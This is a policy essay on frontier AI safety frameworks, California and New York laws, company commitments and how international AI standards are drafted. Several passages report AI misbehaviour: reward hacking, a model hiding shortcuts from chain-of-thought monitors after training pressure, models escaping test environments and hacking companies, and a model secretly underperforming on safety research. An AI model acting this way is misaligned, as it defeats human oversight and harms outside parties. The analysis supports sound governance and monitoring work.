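The law concerns catastrophic risks. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in certain ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to the National Law Review, developers must review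 the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 also requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Because the law requires only a description, a developer could probably satisfy this provision with a paragraph on how it used ISO/IEC 42001, even if it used very little of it. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* reads the law as stricter than its wording, requiring developers either to comply with global standards or to report publicly how they fall short.

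This duty could become stricter. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law each year, and McGuireWoods (2025) lists international and federal standards among the factors the department must consider. If a good international standard for frontier models appeared, the department would have a reason to propose making it compulsory.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text closely tracks California's in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The item on recognised standards is one of them. Large developers will have to implement, publish and adhere to a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The biggest difference from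 California's law may be who enforces it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the Department of Financial Services gets broad power to make rules as well as enforce them, so New York could add detail without passing another law.

If a company can be punished for breaking its own framework, the legally safest framework is one that promises little. Companies also seem to be separating their legal promises from their ambitious ones. According to OpenAI (2026), its Frontier Governance Framework applies the relevant parts of its Preparedness Framework to legal requirements, while the older Preparedness Framework also describes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. The documents people quote when discussing these companies' promises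 are therefore probably not the ones a court would enforce.

US federal rules remain voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. They also agreed to embed outside experts in their development work. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) sees only this last promise as going beyond the pledges that President Biden obtained in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, told Sanger that the drafters already knew voluntary promises would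 not be enough.

### Do companies do what they promised?

Researchers have tried to find out by scoring companies, though the scores measure rather different things.

The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which a panel of reviewers failed three companies on safety: xAI in the US, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. The index grades safety in general, so a company could keep all its promises and still fail because it had promised so little. However, the index does record that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

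Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company could have reached 52 percent by combining the best practices found among the 12. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate. The scores measure only how well the frameworks are written, and a company with an excellent framework might still ignore it.

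In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as published and substantially implemented. OpenAI was still implementing its framework, and it was unclear how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got with theirs. The top ratings relied on what the companies reported in a survey. Eight months later, xAI received a failing grade for safety, which suggests either that its framework was weak or that its survey answers overstated its progress.

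*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), an earlier study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on the eight pledges of 2023. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it would also score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep their security private. The zeros show that the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept this promise.

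In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own first year under its safety policy and found several shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a test may make a model look less dangerous than it is. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy.

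Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much riskier, and it published the problems when it could have kept quiet. Its remedies were mixed. It began to track the missing techniques, which should make later tests better. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a tight deadline produced rushed work. That may well be true, but Anthropic responded to a late test by changing the deadline, whereas the company in the pharmacy example changed its software to prevent another skipped check.

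### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that writes its own rules can also make them depend on what its competitors do. Under the revision introduced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

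The reasoning is that once one dangerous model is freely available, such as a chatbot that helps people make a biological weapon, holding back a second does little to protect anybody. But two models can be more dangerous than one, because a would-be attacker can use the second to check the first for mistakes. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. A review of the revision, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure and its new attention to misaligned AI inside the company. But the review concluded that the revision was not much of a commitment, because it generally did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

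Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The company explained that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

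Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One original aim was to create a "forcing function", meaning that a company that had promised not to train a certain model without certain protections would hurry to build them. The new version is meant to keep that pressure through a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic grades itself against these goals, but they are not hard commitments.

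In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for being open about the change but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, in some cases to make important decisions. Mowshowitz thinks this makes future trust harder, both between labs and between labs and governments, and describes the new text as a plan of action that the company can alter at any time. GovAI was more favourable, saying it would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't honour. It also values the new Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

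Mowshowitz has the stronger case about trust. Anthropic could have made the same argument about careless rivals in 2023, when it made the original promise, and a promise that lapses once it becomes hard to keep gives outsiders little to rely on. But this doesn't make the decision wrong. Whether the world is safer if Anthropic stops while others continue depends on how close and how careless the others are.

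Anthropic's new policy contains two promises to delay. Suppose two rivals are working on models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has strong evidence that both can contain the risk of catastrophe, it must wait until it can match their precautions. If it has clear evidence that neither is close to having such a model, it must make a strong case that its own is safe before continuing. Neither promise applies if one rival is both close and careless, which is when people would most want to know what Anthropic will do. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

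The policy adds requirements when a careless rival is an important part of Anthropic's case for going ahead. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of competitors and state what the company did to warn the public, and the board and the trust must both approve it. The policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing danger from other models.

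Later revisions have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewer. In July it began to require public notice of every redaction, but stopped promising the full report to all regular staff, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, also published in April, raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Frontier Risk considers this version an improvement overall, but calls the new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

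At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, without waiting for its rivals to slow down. The company would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the delay was due to a desire for higher safety standards, not any particular incident. The policy allowed the company to slow down in this way but did not require it.

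A six-week delay matters when, by Amodei's estimate, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, one proposal would block developers from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February, except that the law would apply it to all developers.

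## Whether research itself can be standardised

Most duties in a safety framework begin once a lab has a model to test. By then researchers have chosen what to reward the model for, what data to train it on and how closely to watch it, and some dangers come from those choices. A standard for research would have to apply earlier, when the lab has nothing to sell and perhaps nobody outside it knows the project exists.

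Cihon thought a standard for fundamental AI research was possible but would need deliberate outside support, because regulators and customers mostly deal with products and have little influence over research that is far from any sale. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade pushes countries towards international standards, but it too covers only products and their related processes, so Cihon concluded that it can't help spread a standard for fundamental research.

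But an outsider can also enforce a rule on researchers long before anything is sold, by controlling something they need, such as a grant, a dangerous material or a place to publish. And some AI research is now close to the market, because frontier developers sell access to models that are recent research results.

### A checklist that gets stricter with the risk

The three entries in Cihon's checklist (specification, robustness, and monitoring and control, or "assurance") come from a scheme that DeepMind's safety researchers published in 2018. Suppose a researcher plans to train a model to write software, rewarding it whenever its program passes a set of tests. Under specification, the researcher writes that the program must solve the problem and that changing the tests doesn't count. Under robustness, the researcher promises to keep the tests in a file that the model can't edit. Under assurance,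 a colleague agrees to read 100 of the model's solutions every week. Filling in the checklist might take an hour, which is worthwhile if the researcher realises at the second entry that the model can currently edit the tests.

Cihon meant this as a first version. In a fuller scheme, one standard would sort projects into risk categories, another would list the precautions for each category, and others would cover certification and monitoring. Labs might need a certificate from an independent body for high-risk projects, and monitors might track researchers' use of large amounts of computing hardware in real time.

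The stricter steps help only if somebody recognises a high-risk project before it starts. Computing power is an easily measured sign of risk, but a researcher can dangerously modify an existing model with very little of it. Cihon conceded that current safety practices were tentative and incomplete, but argued for writing them down anyway because many labs with ambitious plans for AI paid no attention to safety at all.

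### What authors wrote when a conference required it

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried something similar in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, good and bad. Reviewers could also refer a paper to a team of ethics experts. Researchers want to publish at NeurIPS, so it can set conditions for them, much as a large customer can for a supplier.

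*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, including 25 percent of theory papers but only 2 percent of papers on applications. This is roughly what Cihon's argument about distance from the market would predict. However, NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers could opt out, and three-quarters of theory papers still included some kind of statement.

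Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. They used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement on average, compared with 3.6 for synonyms of "negative". Word counts are a crude measure of honesty, but authors had an obvious reason to play down harms in a text reviewers would read.

Many authors seem to have put little effort into their impact statements. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year. The researchers called the statement a "burden", and most had spent less than two hours on it.

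The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI might have written it anyway, but the requirement seems to have prompted some authors to think hard about their work. Ashurst and colleagues point out that authors had few examples and little guidance in this first year, and they don't think it is possible to judge the requirement's full potential from it.

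In 2021, after authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist. Authors use it to state, among other things, whether they discussed any negative effects on society.

Cihon's checklist would have two advantages over the NeurIPS statement. Researchers would fill it in before the experiment, when they can still change the plan, whereas NeurIPS authors wrote about work they had already finished. The checklist also asks about the researcher's own system, which an engineer is better qualified to discuss than the future of society. But NeurIPS could require a statement because its authors wanted to publish, and that pressure doesn't work on a company that keeps its research secret.

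### How biologists came to accept rules for experiments

Laboratory biology is a counterexample to Cihon's 2019 claim that standards for fundamental research approaches were "without precedent". Cihon's paper mentions safety standards for biological processes, but its example, ISO 10993, covers whether medical devices harm the body.

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines for experiments that combine DNA from different sources. Scientists had already called for caution, most famously at a conference at Asilomar in California the year before. Under the 2024 edition, an institution that takes NIH money for such research must apply the guidelines to all its research of this kind, including privately funded projects. It needs a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution, and the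 riskier experiments can't start until the committee approves them.

US law is stricter about the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. A lab must register with the government before holding anthrax or Ebola, for example. The FBI checks the people who will have access, government inspectors visit the lab, and the lab must name a "responsible official" who makes sure it complies.

International standards came later. ISO 35001, published seven months after Cihon's paper, sets requirements for a management system to identify, assess, control and monitor the risks from hazardous biological materials. It grew out of a 2008 agreement drawn up under the European standards body CEN. The standard is voluntary, so labs' obligations still come mostly from national law and funders.

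Biology therefore supports Cihon's conclusion that research standards need deliberate outside support, but it weakens the claim that outsiders can influence only products. An inspector can open a freezer and see whether a lab has anthrax. Biologists also usually know how dangerous a microbe is before they order it, so they can match it to one of four biosafety levels, each with its own rules for doors, airflow and protective clothing. And they have a personal reason to take care, because they could catch the disease.

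Little of this carries over to AI. A lab may not know what a model can do until it has trained it, private investors pay for most frontier research, and researchers are in no more danger from their work than anyone else. The closest equivalent to a freezer is a data centre, so Cihon's idea of monitoring computing hardware is a sensible place to start.

Even in biology, people skip steps. In June 2014 scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention wrongly believed that some anthrax samples were dead and sent them to labs with weaker protection. This potentially exposed dozens of staff, though nobody fell ill. The agency's investigation found that the main cause was the lack of an approved, written study plan, a document similar to what Cihon wants AI researchers to produce.

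### A possible rule for AI research

AI researchers now have at least one candidate for a rule as specific as those in biology, which is not to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is called a chain of thought. Developers use other AI models to monitor it, because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. In the software example, the model might write that it can't solve the problem and will make the program print the answers that the tests expect. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

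A model penalised for writing such a sentence can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and training rewards both equally. Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, states the rule more generally, that developers should never train a model on the signal they use to find out whether it is misbehaving.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. None of Google's products came from this run. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the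 model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent over the run.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 later, a rise in line with the signs in its solutions. The number it didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who looked only at the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by a quarter.

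In a comparable run, Google calculated the penalty without using the reasoning, and the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as often as before. This suggests that basing the penalty on the reasoning had made the model stop mentioning them. The size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run, but OpenAI had already published similar findings in 2025, so the basic problem is not unique to Google.

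Several labs could probably agree on this rule. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids using the output of its monitors as a training signal and urges the rest of the industry to keep models' reasoning transparent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues' *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already described the value of readable reasoning and how easily developers could lose it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, including Dragan, wrote it together, which makes it an example of the concerted effort that Cihon thought a research standard would need. Customers had little to do with that effort, since they can't tell from a chatbot's answers how its developer trained it.

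A standard would need more than a ban, though, because a lab can break the rule by accident. The software that starts a training run should first check whether anything that scores the model can read its reasoning. This check would fit easily into Cihon's checklist.

A lab could also follow the rule and still end up with a model whose reasoning nobody can read. OpenAI's Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, wrote that the model seemed to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Mowshowitz thinks monitoring is getting harder partly because models can do more without writing anything down.

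Labs would therefore also have to measure how well they can monitor each model. The 2025 paper asked developers to evaluate and report this, and The Next Web describes how the EU's Code of Practice has made it part of what developers file with the AI Office. The measurements are still immature. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appeared in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet.

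### Models that only the lab uses

A model can do harm before anyone decides to release it. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #178* discussed models in internal use at OpenAI that had repeatedly broken out of their restricted test environments. In one case they broke into another company's systems. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped from a test environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. A rule that applies only once a model is released would not have prevented the OpenAI break-in.

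The companies' own frameworks cover some internal use. Anthropic's, for example, sets a 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier internal model. Among public rules, California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Code covers development as well as release, although a recital to the AI Act excludes some models used purely for internal processes.

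The US federal government focuses on the release of models. Google takes part in its voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. A news report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* described the White House as using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models, even as a departing adviser ruled out formal licensing.

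These rules mostly require a company to assess a model and report the results. They come closer to regulating research than Cihon might have expected in 2019, but they leave the design of individual experiments to the lab and don't require anything like a biosafety committee to approve a training run.

### Who is responsible when AI does the research

Cihon's checklist assumes that a person fills it in, which is becoming less certain. Google found in October 2026 that AI was automating some parts of its AI research, "but humans remain involved". Decrypt reported that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, so about 12 percent did not.

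If an AI agent plans 400 small training runs in one night, a person spending ten minutes on the checklist for each run would need 67 hours, so the lab will probably let the agent fill it in. A software block would still work, because it stops a run whether a person or an agent tries to start it. But Cihon also hoped that repeating the checklist would make safety a habit among researchers, and they won't form that habit if an agent fills in the checklist for them.

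A partial answer comes from biology, where the scientist who leads a project is responsible for its safety even when students and technicians do the experiments. An AI standard could likewise require a named person for each project. That person would decide in advance how much computing power the agents may use, which systems they may access and which results would require the work to stop. They would also be responsible for any skipped step, even if an agent skipped it.

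The person also needs a way to check whether the agents did the work properly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had secretly underperformed on some safety research tasks. A signature based on the agents' own records would therefore give little assurance. The named person would have to repeat a sample of the experiments, or have someone else repeat them with a different model, and the standard would have to specify the sample size.

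## How an international standard is written and agreed

People would have to agree on that sample size. Suppose the UK's national standards body proposes an international standard that requires labs to repeat a share of the experiments their AI agents run. The proposal would go to SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, which would handle it under the procedure for all ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026).

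A country can join a committee as an observer or as a participating member, which is expected to vote and do some of the work. Each country has one vote in SC 42, so Ireland's vote counts as much as China's.

### From proposal to published standard

| Stage | Document | Time for replies | What it needs to go forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, or 8 if shortened | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and enough countries offering experts |
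| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among participating members |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | 6 weeks | The same as at the enquiry stage |
| Publication | International Standard | None | Correction of any remaining errors |

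The UK has to explain why the world needs the standard, nominate a project leader and supply at least an outline. A country that votes against the proposal must give a reason, or its vote doesn't count. Four countries have to offer experts, or five if the committee has more than 16 participating members, so even a popular proposal fails if too few countries will work on it.

National bodies choose the experts, who can come from companies, universities, governments or campaign groups. The experts write the working draft under a project leader, who has to set aside any national position. In this case they would probably argue most about whether the standard should set a number, such as 5 percent of experiments, or let each lab choose its own.

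The whole committee then comments on their draft. Germany might object that 5 percent is too little for research on dangerous capabilities, and the committee has to respond to every comment.

All national bodies can vote on the enquiry draft, including those outside the committee. ISO explains that its members circulate this draft as widely as possible at home and base their votes on the comments they receive. Votes from countries that did none of the drafting can decide whether it passes or fails. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The 70 percent in favour is enough, but the 30 percent against is too high. If ten countries outside the committee also vote in favour, the share against falls to 22.5 percent and the draft passes.

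If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the countries vote again, usually on a final draft whose technical content is fixed. Anyone who spots a flaw at that point has to either persuade enough countries to reject the whole draft or wait for the next review.

This procedure formally defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any group with an important stake in the outcome, reached by a process that tries to take everyone's views into account. It doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained and whether it comes from an important enough group, which gives the chair a lot of discretion. They must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but if they fail they can record the objection and carry on, so no single company or country has a veto.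 The objector can appeal.

If a draft goes through every stage, the votes and comment periods take at least 34 weeks, not including writing time. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the enquiry stage within 30 months or the final vote within 36, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. A first edition comes up for review within five years. If the committee confirms it unchanged, the next review can be up to 12 years away, but the committee can start a revision at any time.

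### Ways in for outsiders

Organisations that are not national bodies can take part as liaisons. Category A liaisons can propose new standards and nominate experts, while category C liaisons can send representatives to the drafting groups. Neither can vote. An international association of AI labs could therefore help write the UK's standard, but countries would still have to approve it.

If several labs had already published a shared rule against penalising a model for its written reasoning, the committee could also adopt that text as a Publicly Available Specification, a type of document meant for urgent needs. The chair can put it to an eight-week ballot, where it needs only a simple majority of the participating members that vote. The specification can last at most six years, after which the committee has to convert it into another type of document or let it lapse.

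This is much faster because people the labs chose have already done most of the arguing elsewhere. The committee has to hold another ballot if it wants to change more than the wording. A government that distrusted the labs would have reason to prefer the slower route.

People or companies can join IEEE working groups directly, without a national body to appoint them, which suits a lab that wants to help write a standard. A draft passes if at least 75 percent of the registered voters return a ballot and at least 75 percent of those who vote for or against it approve. However, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that IEEE is not truly international because its participants are disproportionately from the US.

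### Who takes part in AI standards

In 2019 Cihon found that Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the US committee that contributes to SC 42. Several frontier developers now hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but a certificate doesn't show that a company helped write the standard.

Cihon's count would be hard to repeat in Europe. JTC 21, the AI committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, lists its members on a private online platform. According to the European Commission, the platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

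The committee's own survey in March 2025 found that more than half of its experts were independent or came from civil society groups, public authorities or academia. The Commission cites this result but has no official figures of its own. The "independent" category is also imprecise, since an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client.

Seven European Commission officials also follow JTC 21's work as observers. They can explain what the AI Act requires, but they can't vote or write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

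Four European organisations have a recognised role in representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. Small Business Standards leads the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness, while the environmental coalition mostly observes. The EU funds much of this work, including about €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for ETUC, but the money has to cover all their standards work, not just AI. The Commission concedes that long projects, high costs and a lack of specialist skills still limit what these organisations can do.

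Poorer countries such as Egypt, Brazil and India are members of SC 42. The rules forbid hosts from charging for meetings and ask them to offer remote access where possible. But an equal vote at the end matters less than having a good engineer help write the text. A national body has to find an AI engineer who can spare several years for drafting, and a project can go ahead with experts from only five countries.

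### Why writing a standard might build trust

Cihon's argument that standards bodies help opponents reconcile their views depends on what happens in their meetings. For example, participants can discover that they are using the same word differently.

Disagreement about what a term means can survive the drafting of an international standard, as it did with "risk". The European Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard, could satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system. It concluded that the standard couldn't, partly because the two have fundamentally different ideas of risk. ISO counts good outcomes as risks as well as bad ones, while the Act is about harm. A company and a regulator could therefore both say that a lab had managed its risks and mean different things.

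A vote against an enquiry draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. A delegate who suspects that the 5 percent rule is designed to hurt their country's labs therefore has to explain what is wrong with 5 percent, and everyone else can check that explanation more easily than they could check someone's motives.

Experts who work on the same text for three years also learn which colleagues know the subject and which keep their word. Fort, citing research by Nora von Ingersleben-Seip, reports that ISO and IEC appear to be good at getting countries to work together on AI standards.

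That is evidence that people can cooperate on a text, but not that their employers trust one another more afterwards. The people who decide whether to release a model are mostly not the ones who discuss a standard's wording. For the trust to spread, the experts would have to be senior or respected enough within their own organisations for someone there to act on their opinion of a rival lab. It would help if more of them came from the teams that train and test frontier models.

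### Company experts and closed meetings

Critics of the European process doubt that it deserves this trust. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Euronews (2025) that standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. Engineers can test whether a toy catches fire, but deciding how much bias is acceptable in software that ranks job applicants takes more than engineering. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* adds that the wider consultation under the Act is not binding, which lets large companies dominate.

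The Commission replies that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the result. Both points are true and justify having company experts on the committee, but not hiding who those experts work for.

Outsiders can see little of the work. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies involved. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to open up the process, refers readers to their national standards body for details because current projects are confidential.

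In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups.

The Commission rejected that comparison because members of its expert groups have to declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument against copying all of the Commission's rules, but the committee could publish each expert's employer without excluding anybody. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

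The dispute over documents was about when a standard becomes part of the law. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes are not yet part of the law, and that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

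The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. Her April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), pointed out that the court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked Commission staff to meet the inquiry team and explain what legal means they had to demand more openness.

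Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of each standard before approving it, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced this request on 27 November.

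The suggestions are not binding, and the Commission regards the standards bodies' procedures as their own internal matter. Not much will change unless the Commission presses the bodies, perhaps when it next requests a standard.

There is a case for keeping some of the process private, because an engineer is more likely to admit that a lab's safety test doesn't work if the remark won't be in the newspapers. Such admissions are one way a committee could build trust. The public can also comment on the enquiry draft, but by then the experts have settled most of the important choices, and a reader can't tell which alternatives they rejected or who opposed them. Publishing minutes without speakers' names, alongside a list of experts and their employers, would solve most of this problem while leaving people free to speak.

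Fort points out that ISO and IEC charge readers for most of their standards and depend partly on the income. Defenders can reply that somebody has to pay for the work, and that a standards body funded by a government or a few large companies would be less independent. The court's 2024 ruling covers only standards that are part of EU law, so a journalist who wants to know what a lab's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires still has to find a copy, even though the standard is supposed to help outsiders trust the lab.

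### Years of drafting for models that change in months

Harmonised standards took an average of 6.1 years from the Commission's request to publication of their reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to 2024 data in CEN and CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*. At that pace, a standard requested when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020 would have been ready in 2026.

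AI standards have been particularly difficult to write and agree. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that experts often struggled to agree on which new standards the AI Act needed and what each should cover. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took the exceptional step of asking for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has now cited the first AI Act standard, EN 18286.

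A small group can write a standard faster because fewer people have to agree. But if drafting builds trust by making opponents work through their differences, people who only receive the finished text miss most of that benefit. CEN and CENELEC said they were balancing speed against inclusiveness and consensus. Given their deadline, using a small group was probably reasonable for six late drafts, but it would be a poor way to write every standard.

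Delay does less harm to process standards than to product standards. A test of whether a model can find flaws in software may be useless within a year because every new model passes it, but a rule that someone must repeat a sample of an AI agent's experiments will still make sense for the next few models.

The number in the rule may not last as long as the principle. Five percent could be plenty for today's agents but far too little for agents that are better at hiding their mistakes. ISO and IEC let a committee set up a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. The committee could therefore put the principle in a standard and the number in a separate document that the agency updates.

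### Attempts to go faster

ISO and IEC have a quicker type of document, the Technical Specification, for subjects that are still developing. It can contain requirements but skips the enquiry stage, so after drafting it needs only one eight-week ballot, in which two-thirds of the participating members' votes must be in favour. Much of AI safety would qualify as still developing.

In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a pilot project on "zero drafts" to save time before the formal procedure begins. NIST collects ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text and offers it to standards bodies as a starting point. By the autumn of 2025 it had published outlines on how to test AI systems and on how to document models and datasets.

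A good zero draft could save the experts months, since ISO and IEC require only an outline from a proposer. It also lets people who could never join a committee contribute. But it can't shorten the voting, and the committee can rewrite all of it, including the parts that came from the public.

Fort proposes a larger role for AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to study and test advanced AI. They have technical staff, contacts with their counterparts abroad and no need to sell standards for a living. Fort compares three groups of countries through which they could work:

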